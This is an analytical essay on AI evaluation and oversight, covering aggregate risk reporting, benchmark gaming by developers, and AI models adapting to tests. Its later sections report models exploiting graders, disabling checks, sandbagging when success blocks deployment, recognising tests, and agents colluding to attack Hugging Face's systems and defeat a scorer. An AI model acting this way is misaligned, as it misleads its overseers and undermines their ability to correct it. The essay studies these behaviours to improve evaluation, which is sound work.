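If the public learns only that agents at some AI company could start a rogue deployment, it cannot tell which company to press for better safeguards. Chad Aldeman and Dale Chu, who argued against Olson and Toch in the debate, make a similar complaint about testing only a sample of pupils. They point out that wastewater samples can show how common Covid is in a town, but not whether a particular person is contagious. They also recall how easily states once used respectable averages to hide the results of their weakest pupils, who were often poor or from ethnic minorities.

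In May 2026 METR warned in its industry report that rogue deployments would soon become more plausible, and in July OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The attack came out of an evaluation that OpenAI had started, so it isn't a straightforward example of what METR described. But even a reader who took the warning seriously would not have learned from the public summary whose agents to worry about, and Hugging Face would have had no particular reason to prepare for an attack by OpenAI's agents.

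METR's private reports help companies that want to improve, because each company learns about its own weaknesses and can fix them. The reports do little about a company that ignores them, because its customers and the government never see the criticism.

Olson and Toch reply to the critics that named results often lead to less accountability than people expect. A federal study in 2024 found that, eight years after the current education law passed, states had complete improvement plans for fewer than half of their lowest-performing schools. A programme loses little by giving up named results if nobody acts on them. This is a fair point about many voluntary AI programmes too, but it could equally support acting on named results.

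A more convincing reply is that an aggregate programme can measure the trend while named audits, or the AI Office's powers in Europe, deal with particular companies. For this reason, Kalkar and colleagues treat anonymous summaries as only one of several tiers of reporting.

The aggregate programme should still have an exception for emergencies, as aviation reporting does for accidents and crimes. METR and the companies could agree in advance that evidence of imminent, severe harm would go to a public authority along with the company's name. This would make companies less candid about their worst problems. But it would be very hard to defend an assessor who knew of such a danger and reported only a rise in the industry's average risk.

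### What to add up

The choice of aggregate can change how alarming the same results look. Take the four companies with risks of 1%, 1%, 1% and 20% over some period, and assume that the failures are independent, so that one company's failure doesn't make another's more or less likely. The chance that none of them fails is

0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.80 = 0.776.

The chance of at least one failure is therefore 1 − 0.776 = 0.224, or 22.4%.

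| Published figure | Value | What it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1% | How risky is the middle of the group? |
| Mean | 5.75% | How risky are the companies on average? |
| Highest | 20% | How risky is the worst company? |
| At least one failure | 22.4% | How likely is a failure anywhere? |

All four figures are correct, but a person who might suffer from the failure mostly cares about the last one. If agents shut down a hospital's network, it makes no difference to the hospital whose agents they were.

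The mean can also mislead readers by falling when the chance of at least one failure rises. If six more companies enter the industry, each with a risk of 1%, the mean falls from 5.75% to 2.9%, but the chance of at least one failure rises from 22.4% to 26.9% because each new company could also fail.

Independence is a strong assumption, since the companies use similar training methods and may share blind spots. In the example with four companies, it makes little difference. The chance of at least one failure is 20% if the safer companies fail only when the riskiest one does, and 23% if no two companies can fail together. If each company instead had a risk of 5.75%, the mean would be the same, but the chance of at least one failure could be anything from 5.75% to 23%, depending on how often the companies fail together. An assessor who publishes a combined risk therefore needs to explain what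 the companies have in common.

METR's summary leaves out these numbers, but its wording raises the same question. The finding that agents "at AI companies" plausibly could start a rogue deployment might describe all four companies or only one. METR could say "at least one of the four" or "all four" without naming any company. If the finding applies to all four, the industry has a common problem and probably needs common rules, but if it applies to only one, the other three may already know how to fix it.

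## How developers adapt to being measured

Aggregate reports like METR's give a company little reason to chase a better result, but companies compete by name on public benchmarks, where a high rank attracts customers and investors. Developers therefore want higher scores whether or not their models improve. The economist Charles Goodhart noticed a similar problem in monetary policy in 1975. Goodhart's law, as usually stated, is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

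A measure is useful when it correlates with something harder to observe. A model that fixes hundreds of software bugs is probably good at programming, but this is less certain if its developer planned the training with those bugs in mind. Test scores in American schools became inflated in much the same way.

### Four ways to raise a score

People use "gaming" for at least four behaviours that need different remedies. One is contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Developers train on much of the public internet, so this can happen by accident. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues cite an early sign of contamination: GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from Codeforces, a site for programming contests, but none of ten recent ones.

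A developer can also train a model for the kind of task in the test without using any of the test's own questions. Before a test of multiple-choice science questions, it might have the model practise on thousands of similar ones. This is often ordinary teaching, since the model may really get better at such questions. But it takes effort away from other skills, and buyers who take the score as a sign of general ability will expect too much. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) points out that if the practice questions are close enough to the real ones, the effect is much the same as memorisation.

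Developers can raise their published scores without any special training by publishing results selectively. Meta reportedly tried 27 versions of its Llama 4 model on Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two anonymous models, and published only the strongest. Every score may have been accurate, but scores are partly luck. If 27 equally good versions were each tested once, the highest score would typically be about two standard deviations of random error above their true level.

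Finally, a developer can build a system that behaves differently under test, as Volkswagen did with its diesel cars. Its engineers wrote software that detected an emissions test and changed how the car ran until the test ended. The US Environmental Protection Agency learned of this in 2015. Contamination makes a score a poor guide to the product, but Volkswagen changed the product itself during the test, so regulators did not measure the car as it ran on the road.

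An AI developer could likewise recognise requests from a well-known benchmark or an assessor's account and send them to a more careful model. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, an essay by Urs Gasser, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Fabienne Marco (*Issues in Science and Technology*, Summer 2026), warns of this but gives no example of a frontier developer doing it.

The comparison with Volkswagen holds less well for intention. In *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026), language models wrote programs for graphics chips, and a simple loop kept a new program only if it beat the previous best on a known set of test configurations. Nobody asked the models to cheat, but the loop still selected programs that exploited the test, including some that behaved differently depending on which configuration they were running. Volkswagen's engineers decided to deceive the regulator, but a developer that keeps whatever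 scores best may get a similar result without anyone intending it. It may also end up with a model that recognises tests (evaluation awareness). A penalty for deliberate deception will do little to prevent these unintended results.

| Behaviour | Would a secret test prevent it? |
|---|---|
| Contamination | Yes, for as long as the questions stay secret |
| Training for the kind of task | Only if the developer cannot predict the kinds of task either |
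| Selective publication | No, somebody has to record every attempt |
| Different behaviour under test | Only if the system cannot tell the test from ordinary use |

### The Stanford model

Training a model on the kind of task a test uses is especially hard to forbid, because it looks like ordinary development work. *Strategic Evaluation*, a 2026 paper by Truong, Wang and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, treats this as a game between an evaluator and a developer. The evaluator wants models to do well on every task that matters to the public, in proportion to how much each matters, while the developer wants the highest published score.

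Neither player knows every task that matters. The developer may know some that the evaluator has missed, because large companies can afford private tests. But it doesn't know exactly which tasks the evaluator has. The game has three steps.

1. The evaluator announces how it will score models and how it will choose the tasks, possibly at random.
2. The developer builds its model.
3. The evaluator chooses the tasks and publishes the score.

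If the evaluator announces a fixed list of tasks, no other task can affect the score, so the developer gains nothing by working on anything else. Truong and colleagues prove that an evaluator with incomplete knowledge cannot guarantee the best outcome for the public with any fixed list. If the evaluator instead keeps its tasks secret and scores the model on one of them at random, the developer does best by spreading its effort according to what it thinks might come up. It may then work on tasks the evaluator has never thought of.

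Suppose coding, maths, translation and medical advice matter equally, but the evaluator can test only coding and maths. The developer has 100 units of effort to divide among the four skills. Its score on each skill is ten times the square root of the effort it puts into that skill, so each extra unit adds less than the one before.

| What the developer expects | Effort on coding, maths, translation, medicine | Published score | Average over all four skills |
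|---|---|---|---|
| Coding and maths, because the evaluator said so | 50, 50, 0, 0 | 71 | 35 |
| Any of the four, with equal chances | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 50 | 50 |
| Coding or maths 40% each, the others 10% each | 47, 47, 3, 3 | 69 | 43 |

When the tasks are secret, the published score falls from 71 to 50, but the model becomes more useful. The developer works on translation because it thinks the evaluator might test it, so the evaluator doesn't need to build a translation test.

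The paper's main result is that the public loses at most 4 × *B* × *D* when the developer guesses wrongly. *B* is the largest difference that the choice of model can make to the score on any task, and *D* is the share of the developer's expectations that is misplaced. In the last row of the table, the developer gives coding and maths 80% of its expectations when they deserve 50%, so *D* is 0.3. Scores run from 0 to 100, so the limit is 4 × 100 × 0.3 = 120 points, while the actual loss is 7 points (50 − 43). The theorem shows that more accurate expectations protect the public, but the limit is far too loose to predict how much an evaluator would gain from secrecy.

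Secrecy also becomes less effective over time, because the developer learns from the tasks it sees in each round. Revealing more tasks gives the evaluator a steadier score but teaches the developer more. Suppose there are 400 possible tasks, as in the paper's simulation, and the developer starts with the right expectations. If the evaluator reveals ten tasks a round, the developer has seen 100 after ten rounds, and by the paper's formula up to 100 ÷ (100 + 400) = 20% of its expectations may have shifted towards the evaluator's habits. At one task a round, the limit is 10 ÷ (10 + 400), or about 2.4%, but the random error in each score is about three times as large.

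Truong and colleagues therefore recommend keeping tasks secret, revealing few at a time, and using complaints, incident reports and audits to continually fill gaps in the task set. An evaluator that fills gaps quickly can reveal more. The worst policy in their simulation is to publish every task and rarely update the set, which they say is the default for many benchmarks.

The simulation is limited evidence because its developers respond as the theory assumes, although their pattern of skills comes from real models' answers to MMLU-Pro, a large set of exam-style questions. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a whole market, with language models playing some of the parts. In that market, private test sets narrowed the gap between scores and user satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few.

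The developer's response also depends on the evaluator's reputation. If the developer thinks the evaluator is unimaginative, it will guess that the tests cover coding and maths, and ignore other areas. Another assumption in the paper's model is that the developer wants a high score, which is true for tests of usefulness or of refusing harmful requests. In a test for dangerous abilities, the developer needs a low score to launch, so it might remove only the knowledge it expects the test to cover. Secrecy should help prevent this too, but the paper doesn't show that it does.

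### Two audits of coding tests

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems from public software projects. A model receives a description of a bug or missing feature, along with the code as it stood at the time, and must write a change that passes tests it has not seen. OpenAI published the set in August 2024, after three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems. By February 2026 the best score had reached 80.9% and progress was slow, so the company checked whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to the benchmark itself.

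OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) covers 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least 59.4% of them had serious faults. The most common fault was that the tests required details the problem description never mentioned. One set of tests required a function named "get_annotation", so a correct solution that used any other name would fail.

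The 59.4% applies only to problems that a model had struggled with, about 82 problems or 16% of the full set. If none of those problems can be solved without foreknowledge, the highest possible score without it is about 84%, which the best models had nearly reached.

In a separate check for contamination, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each problem over 15 turns. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description. This shows that their training data included some of the material, but it doesn't show how many points this added to their scores or that anyone intended it.

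Contamination comes from training and raises a score above the model's real ability, whereas a faulty question with overly strict tests lowers the score, even if no developer has ever seen it. The two problems can also combine. A programmer can't know that a function must be called "get_annotation", but a model trained on the published fix may use that name. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, it recalled when a later version of the software had introduced the detail that the tests required.

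The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* suggests that OpenAI may have had a strategic motive, since a contaminated benchmark can inflate its rivals' scores. That is possible, but one of the three models was OpenAI's own, and OpenAI published examples of what each had reproduced.

OpenAI recommended a harder test, SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, also moved its public dashboard to Pro, as its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains. Frontier models' pass rate on Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited Pro too, and published the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. AI agents supervised by humans found 200 broken tasks (27.4%), while software engineers found 249 (34.1%) in a separate review. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July, about five months after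 making it.

A model that scores 80.3% on such a benchmark must have passed some of the broken tasks, amounting to at least 8% of the whole benchmark by the agents' count and 14% by the engineers'. Some tasks had such lax tests that an incomplete fix could pass, and the engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. In other cases the model may have guessed what the tests wanted or seen the answer, although OpenAI had found much less contamination in Pro. Some faults raised scores and others lowered them, so adding or subtracting 30% would not correct the total.

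One study gives good reason not to dismiss all progress on public tests as gaming. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated the same models' abilities from nine benchmarks that developers had optimised for and from ten that they had not. The estimates from the optimised group were only 0.12 units higher on the paper's own scale, a difference the paper describes as small. This result is an average, so it could hide a badly inflated score on one benchmark, and it depends on the benchmarks having been sorted correctly.

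### Secret tests and trust in the tester

The most direct way to address contamination is to hide the test questions. In July 2026 NIST (2026) launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which tests models on data that their developers cannot see. Researchers contribute an unpublished dataset and a task to perform on it, and developers submit models. NIST runs the tests and publishes each model's name and scores, along with a measure of the scores' uncertainty.

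NIST's programme began with three tests and results from a single model, though NIST hopes eventually to have hundreds of tasks. The first three tests cover quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomics and events in videos. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* says the tests focus on large models that work with images as well as text, and that taking part is voluntary. NIST's *FAQs* warn readers not to expect results on so few datasets to carry over to new ones.

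NIST has long tested face recognition software on hidden data, and its reports are widely trusted. AITE should work well against contamination because NIST hides the questions. However, NIST announces the kinds of task (the subjects, in the Stanford model's terms), so a developer can still train specifically for genomics. A genetics laboratory that wants models to improve at this work may not mind, but the score will be less informative about a model's other abilities.

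Secrecy also makes faulty questions harder to find. OpenAI could audit the SWE-bench tests because it could read the problems, the hidden tests and the original fixes. If a third of the questions in a secret test were faulty, outsiders would see a puzzling score but couldn't inspect the questions to explain it.

Readers also have to trust that nobody gave a favoured company an advantage. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and according to *The Benchmark Trap*, OpenAI and the test's maker agreed to keep their partnership quiet until the release of OpenAI's o3 model. OpenAI promised only verbally not to train on the problems. It may have kept that promise, but readers who saw o3's score had no way to check. Scale AI raises a related concern because it runs private leaderboards and also supplies training data to developers. It could sell a client practice material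 that resembles its own tests, even unintentionally.

In *Benchmarking is Broken*, Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025) object that secrecy gives a test's owner sole authority over what counts as progress. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken* proposes reducing that authority by publishing what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so, while keeping the questions, answers and scoring thresholds secret. The SAT, the American university admission test, works roughly like this. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) similarly distinguishes openness about procedures from openness about individual questions, which helps developers train on them.

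Public procedures are useful, but they would not have revealed that a test accepted only one function name. Outsiders need to see questions to find such flaws. Wohnig and colleagues propose retiring a fixed share of the questions in every round and releasing them for inspection once they no longer count. Testers would also publish a digital fingerprint of the questions beforehand, so that nobody could change them unnoticed. This seems the best compromise, because a careless or biased tester would know that outsiders would eventually see its work.

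It also means constantly writing new questions. A secret test would need them anyway, because sending questions to a model on the developer's servers gives the developer a chance to keep a copy.

### Several measures, regular checks and expiry dates

Gasser and his co-authors think better tests will only delay the problem, because developers will adapt to those too. They want institutions that keep checking whether their measures still work. One proposal is to replace a single overall score with several measures that constrain each other. For a hiring system, one might measure how well it identifies suitable candidates, another whether it selects different groups at equal rates, and a third whether it still works well for new kinds of applicants. A developer who uses a trick to raise one score may then lower another.

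*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) proposes judging such a collection by treating each dataset as a voter and counting how many a developer would have to train on for its model to rank first. But adding datasets helps much less if they share a weakness. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro both took their tasks from the history of software projects, whose tests were never meant for grading outsiders' solutions, and both had the same kinds of fault. A second coding test would have been a better check if programmers had written its problems from scratch. Using several measures also gives a developer more scores to choose from in its advertising, so the programme has to publish all of them.

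Gasser and colleagues also want independent reviewers to check regularly whether a test still measures what it was meant to measure. They suggest watching for sudden jumps to near-perfect scores, shrinking differences between the best models, gains that don't appear in real use, and signs of contamination. Scheduled reviews alone can come too late. An annual review of SWE-bench Pro could easily have come after OpenAI had recommended the test and withdrawn the recommendation. The 57-point rise in scores over eight months should have been enough to prompt a review, even though much of the rise may have been real.

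One strong proposal is to give every major evaluation framework an expiry date, after which its tests would become invalid unless somebody revalidated them. This would put the burden on those who want to keep a test. At present, a bad test can survive for years because nobody has the job of retiring it, and companies that do well on it have no reason to complain.

Replacing a test, however, means that new scores can't be compared directly with old ones. If last year's best model scored 80% on the old test and this year's scores 62% on the new one, those numbers don't show which is better. The usual remedy is to run both tests on some of the same models. If last year's model gets 50% on the new test, this year's is 12 points ahead. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* extends the idea by using overlapping results to place models on a common scale, even when they have taken different tests.

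Another method is to carry some old questions over into the new test. But developers have had the longest time to learn these questions, and if the questions have leaked, newer models will look better than they are. The overlap between tests can also be short when old models go out of service or when new ones get nearly everything right.

Good replacement benchmarks are also expensive to make. Reviewers made about 5,100 individual judgements for SWE-bench Verified and still missed many faults. *The Benchmark Ceiling* argues that the cost rises as models improve, because fewer people can write and check questions that still distinguish between the best models. HELM, Stanford's large public collection of benchmarks, grew by only about 20 benchmarks in five years, according to Truong and colleagues.

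Expiry dates still make sense for tests that affect a release or a legal duty, where a worn-out test could do the most harm. To track changes over time, a programme could add a low-stakes test like NAEP, with secret questions that change slowly.

The rules must also cover what happens if a test expires before its replacement is ready. The safeguards that depended on the old test should stay in force until the new one is ready. If they lapse, a developer will gain from every delay, and that developer may be one of the few organisations able to help write the new test.

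## How AI models adapt to being measured

Developers adapt to a test from one model to the next. A model can also adapt while it takes the test, and its developer may not notice. It may score points without doing the task (a scoring exploit), which makes it look more capable than it is. It may do badly on purpose (sandbagging), which makes it look less capable. It may also recognise that it is being tested, which may or may not change how it behaves. These terms describe a model's behaviour and written reasoning, and using them doesn't require a view on whether it has wishes of its own.

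### Exploiting the scoring

Exploits are the easiest of these behaviours to establish, because the transcript, the full record of a run, usually shows what the model did. In a late 2025 report for the American testing centre (then called CAISI), Hamin and Edelman described an AI-assisted search of the centre's old transcripts. They count a model as cheating when it solves a task by exploiting a gap between what the task is supposed to measure and how the testers built it.

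| Benchmark | What the model did | Share of runs solved this way, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Found the answer or a walkthrough online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | Looked up a later version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled the checks it was supposed to pass | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (known security flaws) | Crashed the target without using the flaw | 4.8% |

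Most of these rates are tiny, but some models cheated more than others. On Cybench, CAISI found three cases of cheating by GPT-5, one by o3 and none by any other model. NIST's *Background* to the work notes that loopholes make comparisons unfair because they penalise models that keep to the spirit of the instructions.

This definition ignores what the model intended because, as NIST explains, a score obtained through a loophole misleads the reader whether or not the model understood that it was a loophole. That is the right definition for judging a score, but anyone who wants to conclude that a model breaks rules first has to rule out the possibility that the rules were unclear. Sometimes the rules were unclear. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, the centre had never told models not to look up Cybench answers online. On CVE-Bench, it had banned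 looking up any additional information, although it thought reading the target's source code was perfectly reasonable.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has better evidence of rule-breaking, because it counts only actions that went outside a task's stated scope or that the rules explicitly prohibited. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reports that every model in its hacking tests tried to cheat at least some of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI tested five models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, and gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. This is much higher than CAISI's rates, partly because AISI counted attempts and CAISI counted successes. AISI reads transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability result, and it knows of no published result that was inflated by cheating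 it had missed.

It is less clear whether more capable models cheat more. NIST describes an experiment in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic made the tasks in common benchmarks impossible, so that any pass had to be a cheat. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and the more capable ones generally did so more often. AISI found no such trend among the five models it tested and suspects that the details of a model's training matter more, but five are too few to settle the question. Impossible tasks may bring out behaviour that ordinary ones don't. AISI's most alarming case also came from a task that a mistake had made impossible. The model was so persistent that it tried to reach AISI's testing systems from a service on the open internet, and set off a security alert.

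### Three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

A few exploits can greatly change a result if they occur on the tasks that matter most. In June 2026 METR tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, so it calculated the horizon in three ways.

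| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that an estimate of 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, so its rank among its rivals also depends on the marking rule.

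Counting cheating as failure gives a sensible estimate of what the model achieved within the rules, but it may understate the model's ability, since a model that cheated might also have been able to complete the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving out the suspect runs removes all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a capable model. The resulting upper limit of 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work, is too high to be useful.

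METR said it did not consider any of the three figures robust. It also thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so another assessor might get different figures from the same model. METR still judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on other scores OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is probably the best guess available, but a trend is weak evidence about whether a particular model departs from it, and the scores came from Sol's own developer.

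### Why agents attacked Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 began with AI agents trying to score well on a benchmark. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, in which agents must break into software using a specified flaw. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined why.

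METR had AI agents read the written reasoning of the 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and classify their reasons for joining. Of these 100, 97 expressed interest in learning about the automatic scorer or getting access to it, and for about 60 this was the main reason. About 30 were mainly looking for solutions or for records of other agents' attempts. Some agents had several reasons. Twenty-five were following an assignment from another agent, and 21 wanted to help their peers.

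The benchmark's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs are impossible to break into with the intended flaw. The agents that began looking for ways to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct answers, but they believed the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. They therefore spent days trying to understand and defeat a check that OpenAI had never installed.

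The agents understood the rules. They often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and sometimes that it was unethical, but this rarely stopped them. In about 1,300 transcripts, METR found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents did. Their eagerness to cooperate may have a more innocent explanation, as one researcher said that agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. Under its agreement with OpenAI, METR could not investigate how the behaviour arose in training.

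METR did not have time to check the classification of motives closely. It relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, for the analysis and could not rule out that the model gave a misleading account. The exact counts therefore deserve little weight. The broader finding is more reliable, because the messages and the agents' projects over several days also centred on the scorer.

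### Recognising a test

A model may write in its reasoning that a task looks like a test. The remark is evidence of evaluation awareness, but to show that the remark affects the model's behaviour, a researcher has to change it and see whether the behaviour changes too.

In a September 2025 study, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and reason about written principles against scheming before acting. In tests, covert actions such as hiding information fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the trained models also mentioned more often that they might be in a test, and when the researchers added or removed such remarks, the rate of covert actions changed. OpenAI accepted that the improvement might partly reflect better recognition of tests.

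Awareness of being tested rose much more in a separate experimental run, in which the developers used reinforcement learning to make a model more capable and gave it no safety training. The share of samples in which the model mentioned that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. In March 2026, OpenAI published a closer study of this run, which was part of o3's training. The training included no alignment tests, so the model was not simply remembering them. The share stayed at zero on capability tests, so the model had not begun to call every test an alignment test.

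A broader habit did increase on both kinds of test. OpenAI calls it metagaming, which means reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the model, whether or not the model thinks it is being tested. In one scenario, metagaming increased while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so the model writing more is unlikely to explain the increase there.

Another innocent explanation, which is harder to dismiss, is that many tests are obviously artificial and a model may notice this without changing its behaviour. In one scenario, the model could lie to a safety board about its answers to a survey. It reasoned more and more about oversight as training went on, but its rate of misbehaviour ended close to where it had started. The number of suspicious remarks therefore does not measure how far a result is wrong.

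Such counts can also miss awareness that a model no longer expresses. In a scenario about falsifying logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples at the end of capability training to 2.7% in the released model, while misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI cannot yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for good reasons or learned to stop writing down its reasoning about the grader. The remarks are also hard to interpret, because the model used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever it treated as its judge, and "Redwood", the name of a safety research group, for almost anything to do with safety or evaluation.

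Metagaming seems to be much rarer outside tests. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01% of conversations in a sample from its internal coding agents and about 0.03% of replies in a sample from ChatGPT. These rates come from different models, measure different things, and exclude anything the monitor did not flag. Still, the large gap between tests and ordinary use suggests that the two differ in ways a model can detect.

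### Doing badly on purpose

A low score is very weak evidence of sandbagging. The model may lack the ability, it may have refused, or its tools may have failed. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes refusals and tool faults as quality problems that testers can find by reading transcripts. Poor elicitation can also lower a score, and is probably a more common cause than sandbagging.

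To rule out causes such as a broken tool or a hard question, a tester can keep the questions the same and change only what a good score leads to. For example, one scenario in OpenAI's March 2026 study told the model that it was being evaluated. In one version, a score above a certain level would block the model's deployment, and in the other, a score below that level would block it. A broken tool or a hard question should affect both versions about equally, so a difference between their scores suggests that the model is responding to the consequence.

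OpenAI reported that, by a wide range of measures, mentions of being evaluated in the model's reasoning increased significantly over the training run, but only in the version where doing well would block deployment. In the same scenario, the released o3 deliberately underperformed in 10.8% of samples, up from 1.7% at the end of the capability training. The behaviour appeared to be at least partly motivated by the consequences for deployment or for the model's abilities.

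This is slightly at odds with Britain's findings. According to *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), the law firm CMS's summary of AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models can sometimes sandbag when prompted to, but there was no evidence yet that they attempted it spontaneously. The disagreement may be mostly over what counts as spontaneous. Nobody told o3 to do badly or gave it a goal that required it, but the scenario spelled out an unwelcome consequence of success, which most capability tests do not do. The model underperformed about one time in ten.

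There is therefore little evidence that models sandbag in ordinary tests. There would also be little evidence if they hid it well. That possibility is a reason to design better tests, but it is not evidence that models are sandbagging.

### A promise that leaves out the model

Aggregate, non-punitive programmes are based on the idea that companies will be more candid if the results can't hurt them. But this protection doesn't extend to the model. METR's private reports help companies fix their weaknesses, and fixing a model usually means retraining it or restricting what it can do. If a model treats retraining as something to avoid, it has a reason to hide its weaknesses even when the programme punishes no company.

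Most present evidence suggests that many models have no such motive, and a model that is indifferent to its own future needs no reassurance. METR knew of no egregious bid for long-term power outside artificial scenarios, and gave little weight to the artificial ones. But this may not hold for every model, so assessors would have to keep checking, using tests that a motivated model might distort. The o3 results also show that a minority of responses can change when the model reads that it will lose something by succeeding.

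A second reply is that models can exploit scoring without fearing punishment. The Hugging Face attack supports this. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend for release, and they were mostly trying to get a passing score. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which suggests they were not trying to protect themselves. But this reply weakens the argument for candour more than it helps, because if the agents were not cheating out of fear, removing the punishment would not have stopped them.

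A programme could extend the promise to the model by telling it that nobody will use a particular result to retrain or restrict it. The two versions of OpenAI's scenario suggest that stated consequences affect how models behave, so this might have some effect. But the promise would have to be true, so a developer could discover a dangerous fault and be unable to use the result to correct it. The model would also have to believe the promise. Testers routinely tell models made-up stories, such as that they manage a company or that a board is watching, and a model that has learned to recognise these stories as false has little reason to trust a reassuring one.

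A company that doesn't fear the result of an evaluation is more likely to share transcripts, reports of internal incidents and details of its training, which an assessor needs to catch a model that is cheating or hiding something. METR learned from OpenAI about some of Sol's misbehaviour, including an attempt to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence.

### What averaging cannot remove

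An industry-wide report might seem to need less certainty about each model, since errors in opposite directions cancel out. How much they cancel depends on whether the errors are related. Suppose an assessor averages *n* results, each with a random error of typical size σ (its standard deviation), and the errors of any two results have correlation ρ. The variance of the average is

(σ²/*n*)(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

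The square root of this is the standard error, the typical size of the error in the average. With four models and σ = 10 points, unrelated errors (ρ = 0) give a variance of 100 ÷ 4 = 25 and a standard error of 5 points, half that of a single result. If ρ is 0.8, the variance is 25 × (1 + 3 × 0.8) = 85 and the standard error is 9.2 points, hardly better than a single result. Adding companies would not help much, because even with 100 models and the same correlation it would still be about 9 points.

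The figure of 0.8 is only an illustration, but there are good reasons to expect some correlation. Developers use similar training methods, and a single assessor gives all the models the same tasks, with the same faults and wording. But AISI found that the kinds of cheating varied widely from model to model, which suggests that the errors are far from identical. The correlation is stronger among copies of one model. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face are closer to two observations than to 700, because nearly all were copies of one model and the rest were copies of another.

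A bias that all the models share is worse than the random error the formula describes, because testing more models doesn't reduce it. Suppose four models would break a rule in 12%, 16%, 20% and 24% of cases in ordinary use, but each breaks it 10 percentage points less often when it recognises a test. The assessor measures 2%, 6%, 10% and 14% and reports an average of 8%, when the true average is 18%. With 40 such models, the average would still be 10 points too low, but the larger sample would make it look more trustworthy.

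Low effort by pupils on NAEP, the American school test, is a shared bias too, but it cancels in comparisons between years if it stays constant. The bias from models recognising tests may not stay constant, because a new model may be better at recognising them than the last. For example, a model might misbehave 20% of the time but always behave well when it recognises a test. If it recognises 2% of tests, the measured rate of misbehaviour will be 19.6%. If a later version recognises 20.6%, the measured rate will fall to 15.9%, and the industry will appear to have made progress even though the model misbehaves as often as before in ordinary use. OpenAI's experimental run did not show a general fall like this, but such a fall would be particularly misleading in a report on whether the industry's risk is rising or falling.

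### What a programme can do

Reading transcripts is the most useful habit, because a score alone doesn't show whether a model solved a task or exploited it. There are usually too many transcripts for people to read, so testers use other models to find the suspicious ones. CAISI got better results when it gave these reviewing models the intended solution and examples of what did and did not count as cheating. It also combined the verdicts of several reviewing models, and began with ones that flagged too much, so that people could discard false alarms instead of missing real cases.

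Asking a model whether it cheated is an unreliable way to detect cheating. In AISI's experiments, models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules. The models' written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating, and sometimes a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

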